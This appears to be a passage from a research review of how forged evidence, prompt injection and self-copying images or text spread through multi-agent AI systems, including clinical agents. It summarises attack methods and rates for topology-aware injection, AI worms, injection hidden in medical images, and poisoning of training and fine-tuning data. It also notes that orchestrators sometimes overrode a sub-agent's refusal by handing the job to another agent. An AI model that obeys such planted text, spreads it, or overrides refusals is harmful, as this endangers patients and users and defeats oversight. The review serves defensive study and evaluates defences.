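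Another part of the study supports this by testing thirteen models against an agent that posed as an expert and cited a source for its false answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned 112 of 180 correct answers when it no longer had the original passage, and none when it still had the passage. Only GPT-3.5-turbo changed any answers with the passage in view. But these passages were short and stated the answer plainly. A real source may be long or ambiguous, and a source in a poisoned store may be forged.

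A verifier, an agent whose job is to check a conclusion, can restore access to the source. In simulations with three models, a verifier that retrieved and quoted the source eliminated the errors. One that only asserted the correct answer protected two of the three. In a small test on a real file store, the results were:

| Set-up | Errors |
|---|---|
| No verifier | 15 of 40 |
| Verifier requires a quotation from the original record | 3 of 40 |
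| Verifier only knows that the store may be unreliable | 1 of 40 |
| Orchestrator has instructions to read the record itself | 0 of 40 |

With 40 trials in each row, the results for the three remedies are too close to rank. The result for plain suspicion is encouraging because this remedy takes almost no extra effort, but these forgeries contained signs that a suspicious reader could find. A suspicious verifier might also reject genuine corrections, and a count of successful forgeries would not measure this.

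### Several handovers in a row

If each agent repeats an error with probability p, the chance that the error survives n handovers is:

P(survives n handovers) = pⁿ

If a false claim survives each handover 99% of the time, which is the measured rate after rounding, it would survive ten handovers about 90% of the time, and its chance of survival would fall below half after 69. Results from the commercial products suggest that lower rates are possible. Dividing the number of errors the delegating system made by the number the weaker model made when reading alone gives roughly 91% for the gloss in Claude Code (20 ÷ 22) and 55% for the stacked forgery (75 ÷ 136). These are only rough estimates of a pass-through rate, because the weaker model had a different task when it read alone.

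| Pass-through rate | 1 handover | 3 handovers | 5 handovers | 10 handovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |
| 91% | 91% | 75% | 62% | 39% |
| 55% | 55% | 17% | 5% | 0.3% |

The formula assumes that every agent has the same rate, that the outcomes are independent, and that no agent sees the source or a second report. It also assumes that the claim stays relevant and doesn't come back once an agent has dropped it. Real chains will break some of these assumptions. For instance, a shared memory could bring the claim back, and a long chain might drop it because later tasks don't need it. Wang and Mannby measured a single step from worker to aggregator, and nobody has yet checked the figure for ten steps.

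By the same arithmetic, warnings probably disappear much faster than claims. Haiku's reports on the stacked forgery kept the provenance warning 53% of the time. If every later agent kept it at the same rate, the warning would survive three handovers in about 15% of cases, while a claim passed on 99% of the time would survive in 97%.

If one agent checks the claim against the source and catches the error with probability c, the false claim's chance of survival is multiplied by 1 − c, regardless of where that agent is in the chain. At c = 0.9, the 90% chance of surviving ten handovers falls to about 9%, as long as later agents use the corrected answer.

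### Is a system only as safe as its weakest agent?

Wang and Mannby conclude that the weakest agent determines the safety of the whole system. Their results support a narrower claim.

The gloss results fit their conclusion best, since the delegating systems' error counts (20 and 44) were close to those of the weaker models alone (22 and 58). With the stacked forgery, though, Haiku alone failed on 136 facts and the Claude Code system on 75, so the system was considerably safer than its weakest agent. The system and the weaker model also often got different facts wrong. Of the 20 facts that Claude Code got wrong with the gloss, Haiku alone had answered 15 correctly. Some of this difference is noise, because repeated measurements of the same fact disagreed 13% of the time.

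Strong models can also be fooled when they read the files themselves. Without the telltale signs, the correction notice fooled Opus 5 on 175 of 180 facts and GPT-5.6-sol on all 180. GPT-5.6-sol also accepted 172 of the correction notices that did have the signs. Across every row of the table, orchestrators reading alone made 686 errors in 2,340 trials, or 29%. Wang and Mannby stress a total of only two errors in 1,080 trials, which leaves out the forgeries that orchestrators failed to catch. The volume forgery, by contrast, fooled Codex on none of the 180 facts, with or without delegation. Delegating to a weaker model therefore does the most damage when the orchestrator would have caught the forgery and the sub-agent doesn't.

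It is also hard to say which agent is weakest. In a simulated comparison of 18 models, a forged document changed the answers of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-sol every time, but changed Llama-3.3-70B's answers only 5% of the time. When another agent asserted the false answer instead, Claude and GPT never adopted it, while Llama did in 13% of trials. Across all 18 models, those that resisted one kind of falsehood tended to be more vulnerable to the other.

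It matters more which agent reads the evidence and whether any other agent looks at it. In the warehouse, a cheap model that only formats the final report could do little harm in this way, but a cheap text agent could do more because no other agent would read the storage rules.

This evidence comes from a workshop paper that used invented facts and questions with two possible answers. In real use, a model's training data might include the storage range for many vaccines, 2 to 8 °C, which would make the model less likely to accept a sheet that gives 15 °C. The training data would not include a supplier's bank details or a patient's last dose, just as it did not include the paper's fictional treaties.

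### Other studies of delegation

Wang and Mannby credit the basic mechanism to Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, who showed in 2025 how a file-reading agent could relay a forged error message to an orchestrator and make the attacker's request look more trustworthy. Wang and Mannby add the comparison between weaker and equal sub-agents.

Information can also be lost when an orchestrator passes a task to a sub-agent. *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (Arora, Joel and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with five multi-agent designs on four benchmarks. The tests used harmful requests and injected instructions, not false facts. The table shows the share of tests in which agents running on GPT-4o fully carried out the harmful task.

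| Benchmark | Single agent | Multi-agent designs |
|---|---|---|
| RedCode (harmful code) | 62.5% | 24.5% to 83.7% |
| Agent Security Bench (injected instructions) | 81.5% | 70.7% to 99.0% |
| SafeArena (harmful web tasks) | 46.0% | 15.9% to 33.6% |
| AgentHarm (harmful tool use) | 57.3% | 19.0% to 65.9% |

The multi-agent designs did better than the single agent in 12 of 19 comparisons and worse in 7. Some of the better results came from failure at the task rather than caution. For example, one design fully completed only 24.5% of the RedCode tasks, but it attempted and failed another 40.7%.

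Arora and colleagues also identified where the checks broke down. In the Magentic-One design, the orchestrator gave its web agent single steps, such as clicking a button, without explaining their purpose. The orchestrator in Claude Code was also missing context, in its case the source. On SafeArena, no agent in Magentic-One objected in 66% of the runs. Yet Magentic-One completed fewer of the harmful web tasks than the single agent, so splitting up a task doesn't always make the outcome worse. Orchestrators occasionally overrode a refusal, for example by giving the job to another sub-agent.

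The result also depended on the model. With GPT-4o, the orchestrator stopped most AgentHarm tasks in two of the three centralised designs. With the smaller Qwen3-30B, orchestrators objected far less often, and sub-agents made most of the refusals.

*Delegated Misalignment* (2026) isolates the loss of context when a principal agent delegates to a subordinate. The subordinate receives only the delegated instruction, without the original task or the principal's reasoning, and the principal may rephrase the request or leave out sensitive context. Like the work of Arora and colleagues, it studies harmful tasks rather than false evidence.

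### Handovers that begin with an image or a sensor reading

None of these delegation experiments follows a falsified image or sensor reading through a handover. The closest evidence comes from Yu and colleagues, who studied agents that describe images to one another, but the errors there were the models' own. Their systems began to lose accuracy at five agent turns, and by the twentieth turn they did worse than a single agent. Five methods designed to reduce such errors in single models lowered average scores by 0.5% to 2.6% in a multi-agent system. Making each agent a little more accurate was evidently not enough to stop errors from building up between them.

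The pass-through rate for the warehouse's camera and temperature logger could differ from 99%. A written description can hide signs of tampering, as it did with the robot's scans, which would raise the rate, but a second sensor may expose a false reading, which would lower it.

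## What decides how far contamination spreads

A pass-through rate describes a single handover between two agents. In a larger system, how far a false claim spreads also depends on which agents are connected, whether the content makes agents repeat it, and how much the agents have in common.

### Links and reachable actions

A chain of n agents has n − 1 one-way links, because each agent sends its output only to the next. A fully connected group has n(n − 1), because every agent can message every other. For ten agents, that is 9 links in the chain and 90 in the group. Each extra link is another place where an outsider can forge a message and another path by which a false claim can spread.

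A system's diagram can leave out some links. In the warehouse, the coordinator exchanges messages with the other four agents, which makes eight one-way links. The three sub-agents can also read one another's notes in the shared memory, which adds six more.

The number of links matters less than which outside inputs can reach an agent with the power to act. Suppose nine fully connected agents read suppliers' websites and draft a newsletter, while a separate agent pays invoices. The nine have 72 links, but none leads to the payment agent, so a false web page can at worst spoil the newsletter. Now suppose one agent reads an emailed invoice, a second summarises it and a third pays it. This chain has only two links, but a false account number in the email can send money to a thief.

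Extra links make contamination harder to contain. In a chain of agents, cutting any link separates the agents before it from those after it. If an operator cuts the direct link from one agent to another in a fully connected group of ten, a claim can still travel between them by 109,600 indirect routes that don't pass through any agent twice.

### Topology and the attacker's position

*NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared five layouts of six simulated agents running on GPT-4o-mini. One agent had instructions to give false answers and argue for them. The other five answered each question themselves, then repeatedly read their neighbours' answers and revised their own. The table shows the honest agents' average accuracy in the first and tenth rounds.

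| Layout | True-or-false facts | Common-sense questions | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 93.5% → 84.2% | 64.9% → 65.4% | 86.6% → 83.7% |
| Ring | 93.9% → 78.2% | 63.9% → 61.4% | 87.1% → 83.9% |
| Binary tree | 93.9% → 75.0% | 63.2% → 57.5% | 87.6% → 83.0% |
| Star | 95.0% → 66.8% | 64.1% → 53.5% | 86.7% → 84.8% |
| Fully connected | 94.1% → 80.4% | 63.6% → 58.3% | 87.1% → 85.8% |

The table only partly supports the paper's conclusion that less connected systems are safer. The fully connected group had the most links, yet it did better than the ring, tree and star on facts and better than every other layout on maths.

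The attacker's position may explain more of the spread than the number of links does. The paper's centrality scores, which measure how well connected the attacker is, match an attacker at the hub of the star, the root of the tree and one end of the chain. Contamination might have spread further with the attacker in the middle of the chain, and less far with the attacker at the edge of the star.

Across five layouts, the rank correlation between an attacker's centrality and final accuracy was −0.90 for both facts and common-sense questions, and close to zero for maths. Yu, Wang and colleagues dismiss centrality as a predictor because the average is −0.57, but a negative correlation is what you would expect if more central attackers do more damage. Five layouts are too few to establish a rule, but these results suggest that designers should worry most about false data reaching a hub.

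The spread also depended on the kind of content. Maths scores barely fell, perhaps because each agent could redo the calculation. Biased statements hardly spread at all, and an honest agent surrounded by five attackers sending harmful content still produced far less toxic output than they did. Developers train models to reject biased and harmful content, but a false detail such as a wrong storage temperature looks like any other fact.

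### Why a chain can be both the safest and the most fragile layout

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found the opposite for chains in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. They tested six existing systems on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, with tasks in coding, maths, translation and judging text. They made one agent in each system faulty, either by rewriting its role so that it made subtle mistakes or by inserting errors into its messages.

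Scores fell by 5.5 points on average in hierarchical systems, where a higher-level agent compares work from several others. They fell by 10.5 points in flat systems, where agents talk as equals, and by 23.7 in linear ones, where work passes down a chain.

*NetSafe* asked every agent the same question and averaged the scores of the honest ones, while Huang and colleagues scored the finished work. An attacker at the end of a chain has only one neighbour, so most honest agents receive its claims late or in diluted form. But in Huang and colleagues' linear coding system, the faulty agent wrote the code and the later agents had only that version to test, so its mistakes could reach the final result directly. A chain can therefore protect most of its agents from contamination and still produce a wrong answer.

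The comparison by structure is also rough because it covers only two systems of each type, and the systems differ in size, roles and software. Huang and colleagues tested one linear system and one flat system only on coding, where faulty agents did the most damage, and this may have widened the gap.

Later work supports the concern about hubs but doesn't settle which layout is best. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) found that false claims spread least in rings and most in networks where a few hubs have many links. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) found that the ranking of layouts changed with the task. On BrowserART, a set of harmful browser tasks, fully connected agents carried out fewer tasks than a single agent. On OS-Harm, which tests harmful computer use, every multi-agent layout did worse than the single agent's 4.5%, with 9.1% for the star,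 13.6% for the fully connected group and 15.9% for the chain.

### From an exposed agent to one that can act

Most topology experiments begin with an agent that is already faulty. *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (Liang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) instead begins with a web page or file that an exposed agent will read. The attack targets another agent, which can run commands and change files but receives messages only from other agents. The experiments tested indirect prompt injection at run time in locally hosted systems.

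Splitting the work between agents offered some protection. Two earlier attacks, which had succeeded against single agents in 37% to 77% of tests, never made the multi-agent systems carry out the harmful action. The exposed agent might accept the instruction, but it lacked the tools to follow it and did not pass it to an agent that had them.

Liang and colleagues then designed an attack that took account of how each system divided its work. It succeeded in 40% to 78% of runs, depending on the configuration. They tested three frameworks, five layouts and three models, with 50 runs for each combination of settings. Averaging their results by layout and by model gives:

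| Layout | Average success rate | Model | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 64% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66% |
| Tree | 61% | DeepSeek-R1 | 57% |
| Ring | 57% | GPT-4o | 50% |
| Chain | 54% | | |
| Fully connected | 51% | | |

The model made slightly more difference than the layout. The fully connected group had the most links but the lowest attack success rate, possibly because agents reworded or rejected the instruction as it spread.

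Knowing the layout greatly helped the attacker. With GPT-4o, an attack that used the layout succeeded in 40% to 64% of runs, compared with 2% to 20% for one that ignored it. But keeping the layout secret would be a weak defence, because the researchers could reconstruct most of each layout from the system's answers to questions asked from outside.

The attack also succeeded in 17 of 20 scenarios on local copies of two open-source applications, one for research and one for trading. Each scenario allowed up to ten rounds of improvement, so the 85% success rate is not the chance that a single attempt works. Two attacks failed because the system saved the contaminated text in a file that no agent read again. In the third failure, the input was mostly numbers, which left little room for instructions. A false number could still have been harmful there, but that was not tested.

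T-Guard, a prototype defence from the same team, compares what an exposed agent has received with what it writes. It estimates how far any contamination could have spread, lowers the trust scores of affected agents, and stops low-trust agents from taking risky actions. Liang and colleagues report that it blocked 94.8% of attacks on average.

That percentage includes attacks that would have failed anyway. About 48% of attacks succeeded without T-Guard and 5.2% succeeded with it, so the defence prevented about 89% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. It also flagged between 2.5% and 4.9% of harmless inputs. With T-Guard, the fully connected group had the lowest attack success rate, at 2.6%, which the researchers attribute to its many links making contamination easier to detect. They tested T-Guard only on the Magentic-One framework with GPT-4o.

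### An image that spreads itself

In the experiments so far, a false claim spread because agents passed on their work. Some content also causes an agent to repeat it, so each recipient becomes a new source. *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with an image.

In one simulation, agents chatted in random pairs, and each had an album of recent images. In every conversation, the agent asking questions chose an image from its album and sent it to its partner, which saved it. The attacker used the models' weights to calculate small changes to an image that made agents choose it repeatedly and produce a harmful sentence. Once the image was in an album, the attacker didn't need to do anything more.

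If c is the share of agents that hold the image, the share in the next round is on average:

c(next) = (1 − γ)c + βc(1 − c)/2

β is the chance that a questioner with the image passes it to a partner without it. γ is the chance that an agent loses the image in a given round, for instance because newer pictures push it out of the album. The division by two is there because only half the agents are recipients in each round.

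When few agents hold the image, c(1 − c) is almost equal to c, so each round multiplies the share by about 1 + β/2 − γ. The image therefore spreads if β is greater than 2γ and dies out otherwise. If it spreads, the share settles at 1 − 2γ/β.

Suppose 1% of agents hold the image at the start and β is 0.8. If γ is 0.1, the threshold is 0.2 and the image spreads. It reaches about 12% of agents after 10 rounds and 59% after 20, and eventually settles at:

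1 − (2 × 0.1)/0.8 = 75%

If γ is 0.5, the threshold is 1.0, above 0.8, and the share falls to about 0.3% after 10 rounds and 0.1% after 20. The image is as infectious as before, but agents lose it faster than they pass it on. A defender can therefore stop an outbreak without blocking every transmission.

The experiments fit this account. With 256 agents running on LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, nearly all produced the harmful sentence by round 24. Smaller albums slowed the spread. By round 16, 44% to 56% of agents were producing the sentence when albums held two images, compared with 78% to 90% when they held ten.

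In the best-known result, the image reached almost all of a million simulated agents within 27 to 31 rounds. The paper's summary describes infection from a single agent, but this run started with the image in 1,024 albums to reduce computation. By the paper's equation, starting with one agent would have added about 14 rounds even if every transmission succeeded and no agent recovered. The spread would still be fast, because the time needed grows with the logarithm of the number of agents.

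The simulation also made spreading easy, because every agent talked to a random partner in every round and one agent in each pair sent the other an image. A business system would usually have fixed roles and less frequent contact. The equation describes averages in large groups, but in a group of five, chance could end an outbreak or infect everyone.

### Text that agents copy

Text can spread in a similar way. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues demonstrated an AI worm in a simulated network of email assistants. Each assistant stored incoming messages, retrieved some of them when it wrote a reply, and could copy the malicious text into that reply. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the experiment used 2,000 messages from 20 Enron employees, and in one configuration about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. The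 worm could spread without the recipient opening anything, but only if the software stored, retrieved and acted on the message automatically. The experiment showed that such a worm was possible but did not test it on public email.

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) tested self-copying text in a simulated office application where agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo worked in sequence. The attack succeeded about 20% less often when agents received only part of the earlier conversation than when they received all of it. When they received only part, one agent that failed to copy the text was enough to stop it from spreading.

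The other setting was a simulated town of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that met in pairs and did not share memories. Each agent rated its memories for importance and retrieved three at a time based on importance, recency and relevance. When the malicious text could raise its own importance rating, it reached every agent in about 5 turns with 10 agents and about 11 turns with 50. Otherwise, the infection soon died out. As with the image albums, spread depended on how long the content stayed in use.

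Newer models are still vulnerable. *AgentWorm* (2026) tested five models in 2,250 trials, and the attack succeeded in 40% of trials with even the most resistant one, Kimi-K2.5. The paper also extrapolates that, if each agent is in contact with five others, a network running on the most compliant model, MiniMax-M2.5, would be almost completely infected after about five rounds of interaction.

A September 2026 simulation, *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), followed attacks from agent to agent:

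| Model | Share of agents the attack reached |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60% to 80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77% to 97% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B | 90% to 100% |

With GPT-5.6 Luna, the agents at the edges of the network stayed uninfected in every simulated group. The number of infected agents grew roughly linearly, by about one every two time steps, because agents could pass on the attack only when they met. The rapid spread in Agent Smith therefore depends partly on how often its agents talk.

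Agents also reworded what they passed on. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the attacker's goal spread more widely than the complete attack because some agents kept the goal but changed the instruction that told agents to spread it.

### Shared models, memories and sources

A false result can appear in several agents at once without passing between them. If they run on the same model, one backdoor affects all of them. If they search the same retrieval store, they may all find the same false document.

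A vote by five agents illustrates the difference. Suppose each agent answers a yes-or-no question wrongly with probability 0.2. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when three, four or five of them err:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 5.8%

If five agents are each wrong 20% of the time and always err together, their vote is also wrong 20% of the time. A log of the votes would look reassuring because the agents would agree every time.

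Real systems probably fall somewhere between these cases. Suppose half the questions depend on a shared source that misleads every agent 20% of the time, and errors on the rest are independent. The majority is then wrong in about 12.9% of cases (0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5.8%). Using fifteen agents instead of five would cut the error rate on the independent half to about 0.4%, but the total would stay above 10%.

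Sharing also reduces the attacker's work. To win a vote among five agents with separate sources, an attacker has to mislead three of them. If they share a retrieval store, a single false document may be enough.

Using different models helps against a flaw in one model, but much less against false evidence that all of them accept. In the forged-record experiments, the most convincing forgery misled models from two different companies on the same 175 of 180 facts. An attacker can also prepare for a mixture of models. Gu and colleagues optimized one image against both LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, and it infected nearly all the agents in a group split evenly between the two.

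Shared memory can make one source look like several. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how agents treat stored claims as premises and repetition as support. If three warehouse agents each save a record based on the same false delivery note, the coordinator may count three confirmations instead of one.

### When extra agents correct errors

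The opposing view is that more agents make a system more reliable, because they can correct one another. In the faulty-agent study, multi-agent systems without a faulty agent scored about 5 points higher than single agents. Huang and colleagues then told agents to challenge the messages they received and added an inspector to review and correct messages. In the two systems they chose as the most vulnerable, these measures recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance.

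Connections can spread a correction as well as an error. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) found that central agents amplified truthful information when they were reliable and false information when they were not. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) argues that sparse connections slow contagion but make it harder for a group to correct itself.

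A false belief may also spread without damaging the result to the same extent. In the meeting-scheduling tests in *Colosseum* (2026), several agents repeated a false claim about a colleague's availability. Belief in the claim rose roughly in line with the number of agents repeating it, but the overall quality of the schedule often changed less.

These results are compatible with the evidence of wide spread, because the two sets of findings come from different conditions. Extra agents are most likely to correct an error if they have independent evidence, run on models with different weaknesses, and a check happens before anyone acts. They are more likely to multiply the error if they depend on the same source or model, or see only one another's conclusions. A correction may be too late if it arrives after the warehouse has released a pallet.

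The warehouse's five agents can't check the temperature limit or the logger reading by voting, because only one agent reports each. Copying the text agent four times would produce five reports based on the same storage sheet. A second logger that the carrier never handled, or a storage limit obtained directly from the manufacturer, would add independent evidence. The coordinator would have to compare that evidence with the first reports before the acting agent releases the goods.

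## Hospitals and clinical agents

Independent evidence can be scarce in a hospital too, because most agents would learn about a patient from the same health record. A false entry in that record could affect nearly every later decision about the patient.

### One altered scan

A hypothetical patient has a persistent cough and gets a chest scan at an outside imaging centre. Someone alters the image file, so the hospital's image-reading agent misses a small tumour and reports a clear scan. Software saves the report in the health record. Two diagnostic agents read the record and both conclude that the patient has bronchitis. A prescribing agent then orders antibiotics, and a scheduling agent cancels the follow-up scan.

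At the next visit, an AI scribe, which turns consultations into written notes, copies the clear scan result into its summary. The record now has two entries that seem to rule out a tumour, but both come from one altered image. The scribe could also introduce the first error itself by recording a false medical history.

The two diagnostic agents agree, but they add almost no evidence about the tumour. Suppose 10% of patients like this one have a tumour, and the image agent is normally wrong for 10% of patients with a tumour and 10% of those without. One clear report lowers the chance of a tumour to about 1.2%:

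0.1 × 0.1 ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 1.2%

Three independent clear readings would lower it much further:

0.1 × 0.1³ ÷ (0.1 × 0.1³ + 0.9 × 0.9³) ≈ 0.015%

A coordinator that counted the image report and the two diagnoses as three independent readings would therefore underestimate the risk by a factor of about 80. If the attacker made sure that the report would be clear whether or not there was a tumour, the report has no value as evidence and the chance of a tumour is still 10%.

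Correcting the original report may not be enough. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) point out in *The Model Knows Better* that progress notes often contain text that clinicians copied from earlier notes and other systems. The MINJA tests on hospital data showed that attackers can also poison an agent's own memory, but a health record usually has more readers.

### One passage that every agent reads

In October 2026, Sakib and colleagues used two research systems to test whether medical agents protect one another from false text in a record. MDAgents rates how complex a case is and gives it to one agent or a team. MedAgents has several specialist agents discuss each case until they agree. In both systems, every agent reads the same record.

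The researchers took 591 questions from US medical licensing exams and added a passage to the end of each case arguing for a randomly chosen wrong answer. Of the eight kinds of passage they tested, two gave the model instructions and six used persuasion, such as citing an invented study. The poisoning took place at run time, and the experiment did not involve real patients or deployed systems.

The table shows how often the answer changed to the attacker's choice, counting only cases that the system answered correctly without the attack. PromptArmor, which finds and removes injected text, was the most effective of the seven earlier defences tested.

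| System and model | No defence | PromptArmor | Defence by Sakib and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, Qwen3.8-27B | 28.7% | 14.3% | 4.1% |
| MDAgents, Qwen3.8-27B | 26.8% | 15.0% | 3.7% |
| MedAgents, Qwen3.8-27B | 21.7% | 9.9% | 4.2% |
| Single model, Llama-3.3-70B | 52.2% | 17.7% | 5.6% |
| MDAgents, Llama-3.3-70B | 60.9% | 23.9% | 7.4% |

Discussion helped MedAgents somewhat, but MDAgents on Llama did worse than a single Llama model. Without an attack, most agents in a Llama team agreed on a wrong answer in about a fifth of cases. With the added passage, this happened in almost two thirds of cases, and the wrong answer was nearly always the attacker's.

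The attack also worked on MedGemma-27B, a model with additional training on medical data. In 100 cases with this model, the attack succeeded 53.7% of the time against MDAgents and 44.9% against MedAgents.

Persuasive passages were harder to filter than instructions because they resemble ordinary clinical notes. A false note about an expert consensus succeeded against MDAgents in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama, even with the best earlier defence against that attack.

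### Separating findings from judgments

The models could often recognise that the added text was wrong. When Sakib and colleagues asked a model to check the text separately against the patient's findings, it rejected the text in 84% to 89% of the cases where the system had followed it.

Their defence builds this check into the process. A small model labels each sentence in the record as a finding, such as a symptom or test result, or as a clinical judgment, such as a diagnosis or recommendation. A larger model then determines whether any judgment supports the system's answer. If one does, the larger model checks every judgment against the findings and its own medical knowledge. The software deletes the judgments that fail, and the system answers again.

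This reduced attack success to between 3.7% and 7.4%, and accuracy on clean cases changed by less than one percentage point. The checks cost about $2 per 1,000 records. Qwen also did the checking for the Llama systems, so some of their improvement may come from using a second model.

The defence was less effective when the systems wrote free-text recommendations. For MDAgents on Qwen, it reduced the rate of harmful answers from 26.5% to 14.1%. With the defence in place, an attacker who could see each answer and rewrite the passage up to five times succeeded in 27% to 35% of 100 test cases, compared with 54% to 84% without it.

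The defence also deleted useful advice. Adding a true note to the exam cases raised the accuracy of MDAgents on Qwen from 89% to 98%, but with the defence it reached only 93%. On the hardest question set, a true note raised accuracy from 37% to 83%, but with the defence it reached only 52%. The checker tends to reject a correct judgment when the model lacks the information to confirm it, which is also when a specialist's opinion is most valuable.

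The defence would probably fail in the cough example. A clear scan is a finding, so the checker would use it as evidence and approve the diagnosis of bronchitis. Sakib and colleagues say that someone has to check altered findings at their source, which here would mean going back to the imaging centre's original file or repeating the scan.

### A suggestion to one doctor agent

A false suggestion to a single agent may do less damage if that agent can still question the patient. *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions* (Liu, Mehta and colleagues, September 2026) tested this in simulated consultations where all agents ran on GPT-4.1. A doctor agent questioned a patient agent for ten turns, could order tests, and could consult a specialist agent for up to five more turns. Another agent inserted a suggestion to consider a certain kind of disease at a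 point in the consultation where the doctor agent's diagnosis had changed sharply in an earlier run.

In the main comparison, wrong suggestions reduced diagnostic accuracy from 50% to 48%, while correct ones raised it to 56%, or 60% when they included reasons. Other wrong suggestions imitated nine human biases, such as overconfidence. In 50 cases, accuracy with these ranged from 44% to 52%, so the worst result was only three cases below the baseline.

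The effect was larger in a set of 25 cases, where wrong suggestions during the conversation with the patient agent reduced accuracy from 60% to 32%, or seven fewer correct diagnoses. The paper's abstract omits this result and gives the maximum loss as 6%. Another table of 25 cases gives a baseline of 19.0%, which doesn't correspond to any whole number of correct cases. The study is therefore good evidence that suggestions can change a diagnosis, but weaker evidence of how often they do.

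Wrong suggestions also led to more test requests and more disagreements between the doctor and specialist agents. In one conversation, the doctor agent considered the suggested brain infection but returned to the correct diagnosis after weighing the patient's medication history.

### Medical images and the reports beside them

An attacker can also hide instructions in the medical image itself. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, using 18 images of confirmed cancers, including CT scans, skin photographs and tissue slides. They instructed the models to report a healthy organ, placing the instructions in the text prompt, in the image, or in another image just before it.

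Their attack success rates, from 33% to 67%, are the rise in the miss rate, in percentage points. The last column below instead estimates the share of lesions the attack hid, out of those the model would otherwise have found. This estimate assumes that the attack never helped a model find a lesion.

| Model | Lesions missed without attack | Lesions missed with attack | Otherwise detectable lesions hidden |
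|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 86% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 86% |

Instructions in faint or tiny letters worked about as well as large, clear ones against GPT-4o and Reka Core. Faint letters were less effective against the two Claude models.

The researchers also simulated a small agent system in which a second copy of the model checked the image for malicious content and reviewed the first copy's answer. This did not protect Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. The second copy had the same weaknesses as the first and received the same altered image. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, adding an instruction to behave ethically reduced the attack's success rate from 64.8% to 27.8%.

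All four models date from 2024, and tests on newer models have mostly used text. Sakib and colleagues cite a December 2025 study by Ro Woon Lee and others in which invented studies and guidelines led recent commercial models to recommend unsafe treatments. They also cite two 2026 benchmarks of misleading medical text. None of the three repeats the cancer-image tests, so the rates in the table may not apply to current models.

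Combining an image with a written report can help, depending on which of the two the attacker can change. In *Assessing the adversarial robustness of multimodal medical AI systems*, Mozhegova, Khattak and colleagues (2025) trained models to classify chest X-rays as normal or abnormal using the images and accompanying text, then altered the inputs at run time.

They compared three kinds of fusion. Early fusion combines image and text features before making a decision. Late fusion uses a trained layer to weigh the outputs of separate image and text classifiers. The simplest design adds the two classifiers' scores. The table gives F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms and have a maximum of 100.

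| Attack | Early fusion | Late fusion | Added scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9 | 93.7 | 91.9 |
| Subtle image changes | 90.5 | 92.3 | 14.7 |
| Words replaced in the text | 49.6 | 33.0 | 57.2 |
| Both | 12.5 | 31.3 | 0.7 |

The text came from radiologists' own findings and conclusions, so a model could get most answers right while largely ignoring the image. This may explain why late fusion looked very robust to the image attack, which reduced its image classifier's score to zero. When the researchers altered the text, late fusion scored slightly lower than the text classifier alone (33.0 compared with 37.3).

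Some of the word replacements turned sentences into nonsense or changed their meaning, so the drop in score may partly reflect lost information. Even so, a system that relies this heavily on the written report is unlikely to use the image to detect a false report.

### False medical knowledge in training data

A model that learns a medical error in training can also repeat it in every patient's case. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated this by planting medical misinformation in The Pile, a widely used collection of training text. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful answers rose by 4.8% when misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data. Scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

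Most of the medical terms in The Pile come from PubMed papers and abstracts, but Alber and colleagues found that the names of specific medicines are among the rarest. Less correct text would offset false text about a rarely mentioned medicine, so such medicines may be easier targets.

Their defence checks a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between medical concepts. It caught 91.9% of harmful answers. Because it checks outputs, it could also catch false medical claims that entered at run time, but it couldn't verify that a particular patient's blood test was genuine.

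Poisoned fine-tuning data can change a model's advice much more. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on summaries of 1,000 real hospital notes, paired with either normal or harmful answers, then tested them on 200 others. The table shows how often two of the models made each recommendation.

| Recommendation | GPT-4o, clean data | GPT-4o, poisoned data | Llama-3.3-70B, clean data | Llama-3.3-70B, poisoned data |
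|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccine | 99.5% | 20.4% | 100% | 12.9% |
| Dangerous drug combination | 0.5% | 60.2% | 5.5% | 94.5% |
| MRI scan | 45.5% | 97.0% | 46.8% | 98.0% |

Most scores on three medical benchmarks changed little, so a hospital that relied on them could miss the poisoning. One exception was the GPT-4o model with poisoned drug advice, which scored 61.2% on PubMedQA, compared with 67.7% for the clean version.

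These models did not need a secret trigger, so a hospital could find the problem by asking about vaccines or drug combinations for a sample of patients. Rewording the questions made the attack on GPT-4o less effective, but rewording helped much less when the attacker had included reworded questions in the fine-tuning data.

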